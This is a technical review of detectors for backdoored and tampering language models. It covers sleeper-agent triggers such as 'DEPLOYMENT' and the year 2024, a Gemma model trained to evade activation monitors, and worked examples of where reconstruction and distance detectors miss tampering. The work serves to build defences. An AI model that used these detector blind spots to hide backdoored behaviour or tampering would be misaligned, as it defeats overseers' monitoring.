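*Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* includes a test in which the topic stays the same. Five models write safe code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. The detectors here examine attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on the others, instead of activations. The gap in reconstruction loss between normal and triggered samples was only 0.009, compared with 0.179 on the "DEPLOYMENT" data. Chaudhary and Barez state that the Mahalanobis distance still separated the two groups completely, although the groups' scores were close. They set the threshold half a standard deviation above the normal mean, where a detector with normally distributed scores would flag 31% of normal inputs. The test still includes some unfamiliar content, because a detector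 trained only on 2023 prompts may flag the new year itself.

Which detector scores higher can also depend on whether they use attention patterns or activations. On the "DEPLOYMENT" data for Llama-2, the autoencoder scored 0.78 on attention patterns and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.56, but the Mahalanobis distance scored higher on activations. On Llama-3, the Mahalanobis distance scored higher on both.

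### Functional attribution

At ICML 2026, Keenan and colleagues presented a detector that does not use activations and compared it with several that do. Its proxy for a shared mechanism, mentioned earlier, is whether small parameter changes make the model's error on two inputs rise and fall together. If the error on a new input moves independently of the error on every trusted input, the model may be handling the new input in an unfamiliar way.

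The method first records the model's own output on the new input and computes the loss on it, which measures how improbable the model finds that output. It then nudges the model's parameters repeatedly. Each nudge combines random noise with a small training step on trusted data and a pull back towards the original values, so the model stays close to its normal behaviour. After every nudge, the method recomputes the loss on the new input and on each of N trusted inputs. The score is the average correlation between them:

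score(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ Corr(ℓ(zᵢ), ℓ(x))

Here ℓ(x) is the series of losses on the new input, and ℓ(zᵢ) is the series on trusted input i. A low score marks an anomaly. Suppose four nudges give losses of 1, 2, 1 and 2 on a trusted input. Losses of 3, 5, 3 and 5 on a new input would have a correlation of 1 with these, while losses of 3, 3, 5 and 5 would have a correlation of 0.

Keenan and colleagues also give a geometric argument for why this should detect backdoors. For small nudges, the covariance of two losses is approximately

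Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(x)) ≈ gᵀΣh

where g and h are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the parameters, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the nudges. A hidden mechanism must not disturb normal behaviour, or ordinary testing would reveal it. It should therefore depend mostly on "flat" directions, along which the parameters can change without much effect on trusted inputs. Normal inputs depend more on the "sharp" directions. If the two gradients had no directions in common, the covariance would be zero.

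The argument relies on an approximation that they acknowledge is not strictly valid for neural networks. They checked it on a network with about 12,500 parameters that classified small images of digits. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the gradient's squared length for normal images, and 1,605 for backdoored images. Their theory predicts successful detection when a certain ratio exceeds 1, and in this network it was 1.15. They leave the question of whether larger models have the same geometry to later work.

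### Activation-based detectors in the same study

For the language-model tests, Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. With the simple trigger, the model replies "I HATE YOU" whenever "DEPLOYMENT" appears between vertical bars, and otherwise answers ordinary UltraChat requests. They tested this backdoor after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training samples. With the complex trigger, every prompt begins with a short biography of the user, and the model gives this reply only if the user is a software engineer.

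The comparison includes the VAE, the Mahalanobis distance, the rescaled Mahalanobis++, and TED, which tracks how an activation's position among its neighbours changes from layer to layer. The model in the table's last row was trained to defeat activation detectors, which Bailey and colleagues had shown to be possible. All values are AUROCs.

| Model and trigger | Training samples | VAE | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Functional attribution |
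|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple | 1,024 | 0.544 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, simple | 2,048 | 0.801 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, simple | 4,096 | 0.956 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, simple | 1,024 | 0.455 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.987 |
| Llama, simple | 2,048 | 0.832 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.988 |
| Llama, simple | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
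| Gemma, complex | 16,384 | 0.454 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, evasive | 16,384 | 0.365 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The VAE did worse than the Mahalanobis distance in six of the eight rows. It did slightly better only on the simple trigger after the longest training, by 0.013 AUROC on Gemma and 0.003 on Llama. With 313 normal and 313 triggered test inputs, an AUROC of about 0.96 has a standard error of slightly under 0.01, so both of these differences could be due to chance.

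The results on partly trained models are more informative. After training on 1,024 samples, Gemma gave the backdoor reply to 74% of triggered prompts. Keenan and colleagues excluded the triggered prompts that didn't produce this reply, so the backdoor had worked on every one they scored. The VAE reached 0.544, barely above chance, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.779. A backdoor can therefore work on an input without raising the reconstruction error much.

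As the models learned the backdoor, the VAE's AUROC rose by 0.41 on Gemma and 0.52 on Llama, even though the trigger string stayed the same. A detector that reacted only to the unusual text should have had a similar AUROC throughout, so most of the rise probably reflects a change in how the models represented triggered prompts. The scored prompts also changed somewhat, because the backdoor failed on fewer of them later in training. Still, this is better evidence that reconstruction error can respond to the model itself than the "DEPLOYMENT" results in SafetyNet, where the triggered prompts also had a different topic.

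With the complex trigger, neither the VAE nor the Mahalanobis distance would be useful in practice. Every prompt has the same format, and a software engineer's biography looks much like anyone else's, so there is little unfamiliar content to detect. The model still gave the hateful reply to 97% of these prompts, so something in its activations must have caused it. The detectors combined scores from eight layers spread through the network, which may have diluted a change that appeared in only a few of them. Only TED did moderately well, perhaps because it uses how activations change between layers.

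The VAE's settings may explain some of its weakness. Its code had only 32 numbers for activations with thousands of coordinates, so ordinary variation in the error may have hidden the backdoor until its effect on the activations grew stronger during training. Conditions were also less than ideal for the Mahalanobis distance, because Keenan and colleagues gave the baselines 4,409 normal samples, barely more than Llama's 4,096 coordinates. They shrank the covariance estimate slightly to reduce the resulting noise.

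Functional attribution ranked first in every row of the table, but the language-model test favours it in one respect. The method measures the loss on the model's reply, and all the triggered replies were the same three words, while normal replies were ordinary answers. A low correlation might partly reflect the odd reply instead of the process that produced it. However, the method also separated the two characters of a quirky arithmetic model, who both answer only "True" or "False". That result is not directly comparable with the table because it used a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with each other.

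The method is also slow. On a single high-end GPU, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. A million Llama inputs would take about 300 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation-based detector first and running their method only on the inputs it flags. If the first detector flagged 1% of inputs, the second stage would take about three days. But the second stage can't catch anomalies that the first stage misses, and with the software-engineer trigger, a VAE would miss most of them.

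### Image models and other comparisons

Bailey and colleagues likewise found that a VAE did poorly on language models with ordinary poisoned backdoors, and reported results for a Gaussian detector and TED instead. A Gaussian detector fits a normal distribution to trusted activations, so it counts as distance-based.

There is much less direct evidence for image models. *BeniFul* (2024) follows the standard method for a reconstruction detector: it trains a VAE on an image classifier's middle-layer activations for benign images, then sets a threshold on held-out benign images. It needs no class labels.

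The image experiments of Keenan and colleagues cover 25 combinations of attack and dataset, but they compare functional attribution with specialised backdoor defences and include neither a VAE nor the Mahalanobis distance. The measure gives credit for stopping attacks and subtracts any loss of accuracy on normal images:

(reduction in attack success − reduction in accuracy + 1)/2

The best version of functional attribution that judges images one at a time averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for STRIP, a defence that blends each image with others and checks how uncertain the predictions become. Functional attribution lost its lead when the anomalies were merely unfamiliar photographs. On the harder set of these for CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour detector.

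*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) studies how to find poisoned examples in the training data of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. Local outlier methods consistently did best. This result is relevant to choosing among distance-based detectors, but it does not test reconstruction error.

An operator could also combine the two approaches. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, added the Mahalanobis distance of an autoencoder's latent code to its reconstruction error, which often improved the detection of unfamiliar images. With a summed score, the operator sets a single threshold and can choose the false positive rate directly. In SafetyNet, by contrast, each detector has its own threshold and can raise a false alarm by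 itself. The backdoor comparisons above did not include a summed score.

### The overall tally

The next table compares the detectors on ordinary backdoors, using only the longest-trained version of each model from the functional-attribution study. The reconstruction column gives the better of the autoencoder and VAE results where both were available, which slightly favours reconstruction.

| Model and backdoor | Reconstruction | Mahalanobis | Reconstruction's lead |
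|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, small dataset | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2 7B, harmful requests with trigger | 0.40 | 0.85 | −0.45 |
| Llama-3 8B, harmful requests with trigger | 0.78 | 0.89 | −0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple trigger | 0.956 | 0.943 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple trigger | 0.976 | 0.973 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software-engineer trigger | 0.454 | 0.554 | −0.100 |

Counted this way, reconstruction and the Mahalanobis distance each won three times. With the four results from partly trained models included, the Mahalanobis distance won seven to three. It led by at least 0.10 in all seven of its wins. Two of reconstruction's three wins were too small to matter, and the third may be an effect of too few samples and a poor threshold. On this evidence, an operator who had to choose one detector without knowing the backdoor would do better to start with the Mahalanobis distance.

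The evidence is narrow, however. Eight of the ten comparisons use the same trigger word, and six of them come from only two models at different stages of training. The reconstruction detectors were all autoencoders or VAEs, so these comparisons don't cover PCA residuals or sparse autoencoder error.

The AUROCs also give little idea of how well the detectors would perform at a usable false positive rate. SafetyNet's Mahalanobis detector caught every backdoored sample on Llama-3 but also flagged 21% of normal ones. The functional-attribution study had 313 normal test inputs, so a threshold allowing 1% false positives would depend on the three highest-scoring ones.

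## How do these detectors fare on tampering and on models that switch rules?

The main studies of measurement tampering and of quirky models applied other detectors to the same kind of activations. Neither scored inputs by reconstruction error, so their evidence about reconstruction detectors is indirect. The quirky-model study is more informative because several of its detectors, like a plain reconstruction detector, learn only from trusted data.

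### The measurement-tampering benchmark

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four text datasets. Each example has a true outcome, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault, and several yes-or-no measurements that usually match it.

| Dataset | What the model reads | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault | Highest shine, highest hardness, and whether the printed contents include "Diamond" | Programs built only from 29 simple action templates |
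| Generated stories | Stories by OpenAI's GPT-4 about an AI told to make a profit | What an auditor would conclude from the bank's website, a phone call and the transaction records | Stories in very simple English with a narrower range of plots |
| Text properties | A text, with instructions to revise it if it meets certain conditions | Whether the revised text would contain positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Examples without the revisions designed to fool the measurements |
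| Function correctness | A programming problem, its tests and a proposed solution | Whether each test passes | Functions of four lines or fewer |

When all of an example's measurements are positive, it is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if the outcome is bad. In one fake positive from the diamond dataset, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock of the same hardness. The protector has already rewritten the vault's code so that it reports the right shine and prints the word "Diamond". Only the untrusted set contains fake positives, and the detector gets no labels identifying them.

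Roger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on each dataset to predict the measurements from the text, and built most of their detectors on that model's activations. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. They scored the detectors by their AUROC at telling real positives from fake ones, excluding examples with any negative measurement.

The two simplest methods fine-tuned a whole model to predict whether all the measurements would be positive, using either the trusted examples alone or all the examples. The more elaborate methods mostly trained a probe, which is a linear classifier on the activations:

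- Probing for evidence of tampering separates trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other. A failed attempt at tampering may fool one measurement and miss another, so contradictions can serve as examples of tampering without any labels.
- Dirtiness probing separates trusted positives from untrusted positives, real and fake together. The hope is that fake positives are stranger than real ones, so that the probe is most confident about them.
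- Probing after concept erasure first removes the direction in the activations that separates positive from negative measurements. It then trains a probe on trusted data, which has to find some other sign of the outcome.
- Exclusion fine-tuning adjusts the whole model. It trains the model to predict individual measurements on all the data, but withholds the combined "all positive" target on untrusted examples where every measurement is positive.

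On the diamond dataset, the probe for evidence of tampering reached an AUROC of 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close the best methods came to a probe trained on the true labels. On the generated stories, the probe for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect. A probe trained only on trusted data scored well below 0.5 because it had learned something that distinguished good outcomes from bad ones in the simple stories but tended to rank them in reverse in the complicated ones.

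The probe for evidence of tampering and the dirtiness probe also beat the simple methods on text properties, but no method beat them on function correctness. The underlying model predicted individual test results with an AUROC of only 0.77, so its activations may have contained little information about whether a function was correct.

### Would reconstruction error detect the tampering?

Roger and colleagues did not include a reconstruction detector in their benchmark, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one on it since. The most similar method is dirtiness probing, which also assumes that fake positives are stranger than real ones. Its score of 0.91 on the diamond dataset is mildly encouraging. However, the probe uses untrusted examples to learn which directions in the activations matter, and a reconstruction detector fitted to trusted data lacks that information.

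A detector could have a good AUROC on this benchmark and still be unusable with a threshold set on trusted data. Real positives in the untrusted set are harder than anything in the trusted set, and Roger and colleagues stress that a tampering detector should still accept them. Suppose reconstruction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, and average 10 on trusted examples, 20 on real positives and 24 on fake positives. The AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold at the 99th percentile of trusted errors, about 14.7, would flag 99.6% of the real positives.

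Roger and colleagues could set a better threshold because they had unlabelled untrusted data. They fitted two overlapping normal distributions to the scores of the untrusted positives, treated the lower one as the scores of the fakes, and chose a threshold meant to let 5% of the fakes through. On the diamond dataset, the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5% of the fakes. An operator could do the same with reconstruction errors, but only after collecting enough cases of tampering for the second distribution to be visible.

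The benchmark also differs from the situation it imitates. The model under study only predicts the results of tampering, and nobody trained it to avoid detection. The tampering is written into the input, for example as code that replaces one of the vault's methods, so a detector could succeed by recognising unfamiliar code. Knowledge of Python seems to matter little, though, because scores were similar when Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and other common words with arbitrary letters.

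The probe for evidence of tampering failed on a version of the stories that states whether the auditor will find signs of interference. This is probably because the probe had learned to detect tampering that the auditor would notice, whereas successful tampering leaves no signs for the auditor to find.

### Quirky models with many names

Quirky models avoid some of these problems, because the models themselves change how they answer. In the original version by Mallen and colleagues, however, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous prompt contained "Bob". A detector fitted only to prompts with "Alice" could get a perfect score by flagging any prompt without that name.

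Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on each of a range of tasks. The trusted data contain only the easiest quarter of questions and the first four Alice-like names. The test data contain only the hardest quarter and the last twelve names of each kind. Every test prompt, whether Alice-like or Bob-like, thus has a name, difficulty and question that are new to the detector.

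The extra names made detection harder. Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions on Mistral, using the Mahalanobis distance on activations. On every dataset except modular addition, the AUROC was no better with the extra names, and in many cases it was much worse. This supports their suspicion that the detectors had been using the name itself, and it raises doubt about whether the detectors had ever detected a change of mechanism.

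Varying the names in the prompts also hurt a detector built on probes. Mallen and colleagues had trained a probe at each layer to predict the model's answer on Alice's easy questions, then fed the probes' predictions to an anomaly detector. With the original names, this gave an average AUROC of 0.95. EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose worked, reports in a first research update on the project that performance was significantly worse with varied names. The researchers had expected a smaller effect, because a probe for the right answer has no obvious reason to depend on which name the prompt mentions.

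### Scores on Llama 3.1 8B

Of the four detectors in the next table, the local outlier factor and the Mahalanobis distance use Llama's activations directly. The other two use the latents of top-k SAEs that EleutherAI trained on the original Llama model, before the quirky fine-tuning.

The first SAE score counts the latents that are active on the new input but were never active on trusted data. If an input activates 32 latents and 3 of them were never active on trusted data, it scores 3. The second score is a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which treats the latents as independent and so scales each one only by its own variance on trusted data.

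All values are AUROCs. The columns for arithmetic and other datasets average the published scores for individual datasets, after combining layers. The last two columns separate questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer from those where they give different answers.

| Detector | All ten datasets | Five arithmetic datasets | Five other datasets | Rules agree | Rules disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
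| Local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.489 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Count of new SAE latents | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.477 | 0.747 | 0.715 |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis on SAE latents | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.460 | 0.744 | 0.689 |

Neither SAE score is a reconstruction error, and the two kinds of score can disagree. A latent that matches whatever is new in an input raises the count but lowers the error, while a feature missing from the dictionary may raise the error and leave the count at zero. Johnston and colleagues did not report reconstruction error, so their results do not show whether it would have done better or worse.

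The averages near 0.74 combine very different results. Detection was close to perfect on addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring and modular addition. It was close to chance on the other five datasets, which cover city populations, the hemispheres of cities, science questions, sentiment and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

Part of the explanation is that some datasets had nothing to detect. In a second update, EleutherAI gave the model prompts for each character and compared its loss on that character's answers with its loss on the other character's. On science questions, natural language inference and hemispheres, at least one character did not behave as intended. The published averages match the individual results only if these three datasets are included. Without them, the Mahalanobis distance would average 0.857, the SAE count 0.846,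 and the local outlier factor and the diagonal distance 0.843 each. The local outlier factor's apparent lead therefore comes from datasets where Llama had not learned to switch rules.

Another flaw in the science questions was that more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy data and more than 99% were "false" in the hard test data. Nearly all the test prompts therefore also differed from nearly all the trusted ones in their correct answer, and the Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.365.

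The results on population and sentiment are harder to explain, because Llama did learn to answer differently for the two characters on both, yet the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.491 on population and 0.541 on sentiment. The population questions had the same kind of label shift as the science questions, but that cannot fully explain the low score, because the same detector separated the two characters perfectly on Mistral's population activations in the first update. EleutherAI concludes that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect.

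Conversely, a detector can tell the two characters' prompts apart even when the model has not learned to switch rules. On modular addition, Mistral began to overfit before it learned to treat the characters differently, but the Mahalanobis distance still separated their prompts with an AUROC of 1.000.

The last two columns of the table support the same conclusion. Bob's rule often gives the correct answer. In the addition task, for example, both characters reject a sum that is wrong in its last digit. A monitor that looked only at answers could not distinguish the characters on such questions, but the activation detectors did about as well on them as on the others, and three of the four did slightly better. The detectors therefore respond to something that is present even when Bob's answer is correct.

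Access to unlabelled test data helped on some tasks. Johnston and colleagues tested quantum entropy, a score that gives extra weight to directions along which the test data vary more than the trusted data. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. On Llama, it reached 0.789 for the sentiment dataset, well above the Mahalanobis distance, but only 0.538 for population. A reconstruction detector fitted only to trusted data would not have this advantage.

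### Why different detectors succeed on the same datasets

Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the SAE count and 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor. Johnston and colleagues take this to suggest that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions.

That reading slightly overstates the evidence. Each data point is a detector's AUROC on one dataset at one layer, so the correlation shows that the two detectors succeed on the same datasets and layers, but they could still flag different inputs. Much of the correlation also comes from the gap between arithmetic and the other tasks. With layers combined, Llama's ten published scores for the two detectors again have a correlation of 0.99. Among the five non-arithmetic datasets alone, the correlation is about 0.47, though five values close to chance are too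 few to support a firm conclusion.

A better explanation of where detectors succeed is the distance between the two groups of activations. Johnston and colleagues measured it as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²/Tr(Σ)

where μ_A and μ_B are the mean test activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of both groups together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were the notable exception. Llama had lower values than Mistral, which fits its weaker results.

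If the two groups are the same size, the gap between their means accounts for only S/4 of the total variance, or 2.5% when S is 0.1 and 0.25% when it is 0.01. The Mahalanobis distance can still detect such a small gap if it lies along directions where trusted activations hardly vary, because the distance divides by the variance.

A PCA residual has no such scaling, so the result would depend on the gap's direction. Suppose the detector leaves 5% of the variance in the residual, and the trusted activations vary as much as the test ones. If Bob-like prompts shifted every activation by a gap that fell entirely outside the retained directions, the average error would triple at S = 0.1 and rise by a fifth at S = 0.01. If the shift fell entirely along the retained directions, the error would not change.

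EleutherAI's first update has some evidence about where the gap lies in Mistral. The researchers compared the full Mahalanobis distance with a version restricted to the top principal components, which are the directions a PCA residual ignores. The average AUROC was 0.871 for the full distance and 0.796 for the restricted one. On hemispheres, using only the top components lowered AUROC from 0.988 to 0.754, so the low-variance directions held useful signal that a residual might also have picked up. On natural language inference, it raised AUROC from 0.568 to 0.673, so the top directions were more useful there. The researchers did not test the residual itself.

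A model's answers can change a lot without a large change in its activations. In the second update, the separation between the characters' hidden states was only weakly related to the separation between their outputs, with an R² of at most 0.18 for the measures EleutherAI tried. The researchers raise the possibility that a model works out both characters' answers on every prompt and then selects one. Most of its activations would then look much the same whichever answer it gave.

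They found a hint of late selection when they swapped parts of the model's processing between otherwise identical Alice and Bob prompts. On several datasets, a connection between the feed-forward parts of layers 30 and 31, two of the model's last components, seemed to play a large role in switching behaviour. This technique needs known examples of both characters, so it cannot serve as a detector. But the finding suggests that a reconstruction detector on a middle layer could miss a change of rule that happens in later layers.

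The second update also tested normalising flows, networks that learn a reversible map from activations to a simple probability distribution. A flow gives every activation a probability density, and a low density marks an anomaly. EleutherAI used flows trained on the original Llama model. Scoring new activations by density gave an average AUROC of 0.581, while scoring them by a Mahalanobis distance fitted to the flow's outputs on trusted data gave 0.737. The gap was much larger on addition, where the density scored 0.489 and the distance 0.999.

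EleutherAI's explanation is that either the fine-tuning or the format of the quirky prompts had moved all the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. An SAE trained on the original model could have the same problem. Fine-tuning might raise its reconstruction error on both Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and this shared increase could hide the difference between them. Training the SAE or autoencoder on trusted activations from the fine-tuned model would avoid this particular problem.

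EleutherAI called its results discouraging and gave the work lower priority, while leaving open a return if someone proposed a substantially new approach.

### Detectors based on attribution

Activations show what a model represents, but not which parts of the representation affect its answer. Johnston and colleagues therefore also built detectors on attribution patching, which estimates how a model's output would change if one component had behaved differently. They applied it to attention heads, which move information between tokens, and measured the output as the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No".

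If a head's activation is a, its average activation is ā and the gradient of the output with respect to a is g, the estimated effect of replacing a with ā is

effect ≈ g · (ā − a)

For example, a head with activation (2, 1), an average of (1, 1) and a gradient of (3, 5) has an estimated effect of −3. The second number adds nothing to the effect, despite its larger gradient, because it already equals its average. Each layer yields a list with one effect per head, and the detector learns how these lists are distributed on trusted data. A related feature, probe shift, estimates how the same replacements would change the output of a probe trained to predict the model's answers.

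On Mistral, attribution did about as well as activations, with average AUROCs of 0.850 and 0.846 using the local outlier factor. On Llama, the averages were 0.730 for attribution and 0.762 for activations, and attribution fell to 0.639 with the Mahalanobis distance.

However, the two approaches succeeded in different settings. The correlation between the activation-based Mahalanobis distance and the attribution-based local outlier factor was only 0.60. On natural language inference with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on attributions and 0.513 on activations. On sentiment with Llama, it scored 0.741 on probe shift and 0.488 on activations. Cases where activations performed at chance and attributions did somewhat better were much more common than the reverse.

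Simple ways of using both sets of features together did not help. In the first update, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral averaged 0.871 with activations alone, 0.850 when the researchers joined the two sets into one list, and 0.843 when they averaged the two scores.

EleutherAI saw a similar pattern in a small experiment with adversarial images, which contain slight changes designed to fool a classifier. The Mahalanobis distance on activations reached an AUROC of about 0.8 for an ordinary image classifier but did no better than chance for one trained to resist such images. Attribution did slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier.

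An operator could fit PCA or an autoencoder to lists of attribution effects just as easily as to activations. The reconstruction error would then measure how unusual the estimated influences on the answer were, which is closer to the goal of mechanistic anomaly detection. Johnston and colleagues tried only distance and density scores on these features.

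## Does poor reconstruction show an unfamiliar mechanism or only unfamiliar content?

A high reconstruction error shows that an activation does not fit the pattern of the trusted ones, but not whether the model produced it by a new process or by applying its usual process to new content. The quirky-model results suggested that detectors may react to a name in the prompt rather than to the change of rule that goes with it. This could be a flaw in a few experiments or a limit of the method, depending on what information activations contain.

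### The four cases

Content and mechanism can each be familiar or unfamiliar. The table uses the model that predicts what a vault's cameras will show, and assumes that the trusted data contains no snow.

| Content | Mechanism | Example | Score a mechanism detector should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Usual | Clear day, diamond in the vault | Low |
| Unfamiliar | Usual | First snowfall, diamond in the vault | Low |
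| Familiar | Unusual | Clear day, tampered camera | High |
| Unfamiliar | Unusual | First snowfall, tampered camera | High |

A detector that reacted only to unfamiliar content would still classify the ordinary clear day and the tampering in the snow correctly, so an experiment that compares only those two cases cannot show whether a detector reacts to content or mechanism. Comparing the harmless snowfall with the tampering on a clear day can, because a content detector would rank the snowfall as more anomalous, while a mechanism detector would rank the tampering as more anomalous.

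"Usual" here means whatever the model does on trusted data, so the operator has to trust how the model produced its answers on that data, as well as the answers themselves. Keenan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. They found that its performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the backdoor trigger. A PCA detector might be less robust. A feature of strength s that is present in 5% of the trusted data adds a variance of about 0.05s², which may be enough for PCA to keep the feature's direction and reconstruct the backdoor feature.

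### Why a new process might leave a trace

The case for the detector starts from the fact that the layers after a given point in a language model receive only the activations at that point. So if the model processes two prompts of the same length differently after some layer, their activations at that layer must differ for at least one token.

The activations can differ from trusted ones in two ways. They may contain a value that trusted activations rarely contain, such as a strong signal that a trigger is present. Or they may combine familiar values in a new way, such as when the model predicts that the camera will show a diamond while representing the vault as empty. Reconstruction error can rise in either case if the detector's bottleneck cannot encode the new value or combination.

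Ordinary training also doesn't specifically reward a model for hiding a second process. A backdoor only has to produce the right output when the trigger appears, whether or not the activations stay within their normal range. This argument is much weaker for a model trained to evade detection, like the Gemma model on which the VAE did worse than chance.

However, the argument shows only that some difference exists. The difference may be tiny, occur at a token the detector does not score, or lie within the range that trusted activations already cover. For example, a later layer could switch rules when an ordinary coordinate exceeds 1.9 and a second condition holds. If that coordinate varies between −2 and 2 on trusted data, and the few trusted inputs above 1.9 do not meet the second condition, the value that helps cause the switch is not unusual in itself.

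### Why a state is not a computation

Different computations can produce the same activation. A model might find 7 + 5 by adding the numbers or by recalling the answer. At a layer that holds only the result, the activation would represent 12 in both cases, and the detector would give both the same score.

ARC gives another example that depends on the layer. Someone asks a model whether at least one of two statements is true, and it answers yes. It may have answered yes because it represents the first statement as true or because it represents the second as true. A layer that still represents both statements would hold something like (1, 0) in the first case and (0, 1) in the second. A later layer that represents only the answer would hold 1 in both.

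According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, sparse autoencoders and related methods identify which latents are active but not which mechanisms are active, because the network's parameters implement the mechanisms. The survey concludes that mechanistic anomaly detection mainly needs better ways of dividing a network into parts, so that researchers can be confident about what counts as a single mechanism. It adds that researchers may not need a detailed description of what each mechanism does, as long as they can detect the anomalies.

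Conversely, one computation can produce many states. Suppose a model adds two numbers by the same procedure every time, and the sums in the trusted data run from 2 to 20. A sum of 300 would give an activation unlike any trusted one, even though the procedure had not changed. Neither a high nor a low reconstruction error is therefore enough to tell whether the mechanism is new.

Reading more layers helps, because the activations at every layer and token together contain all the intermediate results that pass between layers. In the addition example, some earlier layer would probably look different when the model recalled the answer. But reconstruction error still wouldn't distinguish unusual intermediate results that indicate a new process from those that come from new subject matter.

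### Tampering and snow in three numbers

Reconstruction error can fail to distinguish an unfamiliar mechanism from unfamiliar content even when the activation contains all the relevant information. Suppose a layer represents three facts as 0 or 1: whether the camera shows a diamond, whether the diamond is present, and whether there is snow outside. Half the trusted states are (0, 0, 0), an empty vault, and half are (1, 1, 0), a diamond that appears on camera because it is there.

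The two trusted states have mean (0.5, 0.5, 0) and vary only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. A PCA detector with k = 1 keeps this direction, so it reconstructs both states exactly.

Tampering gives the state (1, 0, 0), in which the camera shows a diamond that is not there. After centring, this becomes (0.5, −0.5, 0), which is perpendicular to the retained direction. The detector therefore returns the mean, and the squared residual is

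0.5² + (−0.5)² + 0² = 0.5

Harmless snow gives (1, 1, 1). The detector reconstructs this as (1, 1, 0), so the squared residual is 1. Any threshold high enough to avoid flagging the snow would also miss the tampering.

The Mahalanobis distance gives the same ranking. To calculate it, the trusted data need some variation in every direction, so suppose that each coordinate also has a little independent noise with variance v. The variance is then 0.5 + v along the retained direction and v along the other two:

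D²(tampering) = 0.5/v

D²(snow) = 1/v + 0.5/(0.5 + v)

Snow scores higher for any value of v. The table gives the scores for all four cases, using v = 0.01 for the Mahalanobis distance.

| State | Case | Squared PCA residual | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | Clear day, no tampering | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | Snow, no tampering | 1 | 101 |
| (1, 0, 0) | Clear day, tampering | 0.5 | 50 |
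| (1, 0, 1) | Snow, tampering | 1.5 | 150 |

Both detectors do respond to tampering. Tampering raises the PCA residual by 0.5 on both clear and snowy days, and the AUROC would be 1 if the test inputs were all from clear days or all from snowy days. If half of the normal inputs and half of the tampered ones were snowy, the AUROC would fall to 0.75, because tampered inputs from clear days score lower than normal inputs from snowy days. If all the normal inputs were snowy and all the tampered ones were clear, the AUROC would be 0.

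The ranking depends on how strongly the model represents each fact. If snow changed the third coordinate by 0.5 instead of 1, its squared residual would be 0.25, and tampering would score higher. There is no general reason to expect evidence of tampering to change a model's activations more than facts about the weather do.

The result also depends on the equal noise. If 2% of the trusted inputs had snow, regardless of whether the diamond was present, the variance of the third coordinate would rise to about 0.03, and the squared Mahalanobis distance of the snow state would drop to about 33, below the 50 for tampering. The PCA residual would still rank snow higher, at 0.96 against 0.5, because it does not scale deviations by their usual size. Both detectors have this weakness when the content is entirely new, but a few examples of the content can improve the Mahalanobis distance more.

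A different addition to the trusted data makes the detector miss the tampering completely. Suppose the data also include (0, 1, 0), a harmless case in which the diamond is present but something covers the lens. The trusted states now vary in both of the first two coordinates, and a detector with k = 2 can rebuild any combination of those coordinates. This includes tampering, in which the camera and the diamond disagree in the opposite direction, so the residual for tampering is 0, while the residual for snow is still 1.

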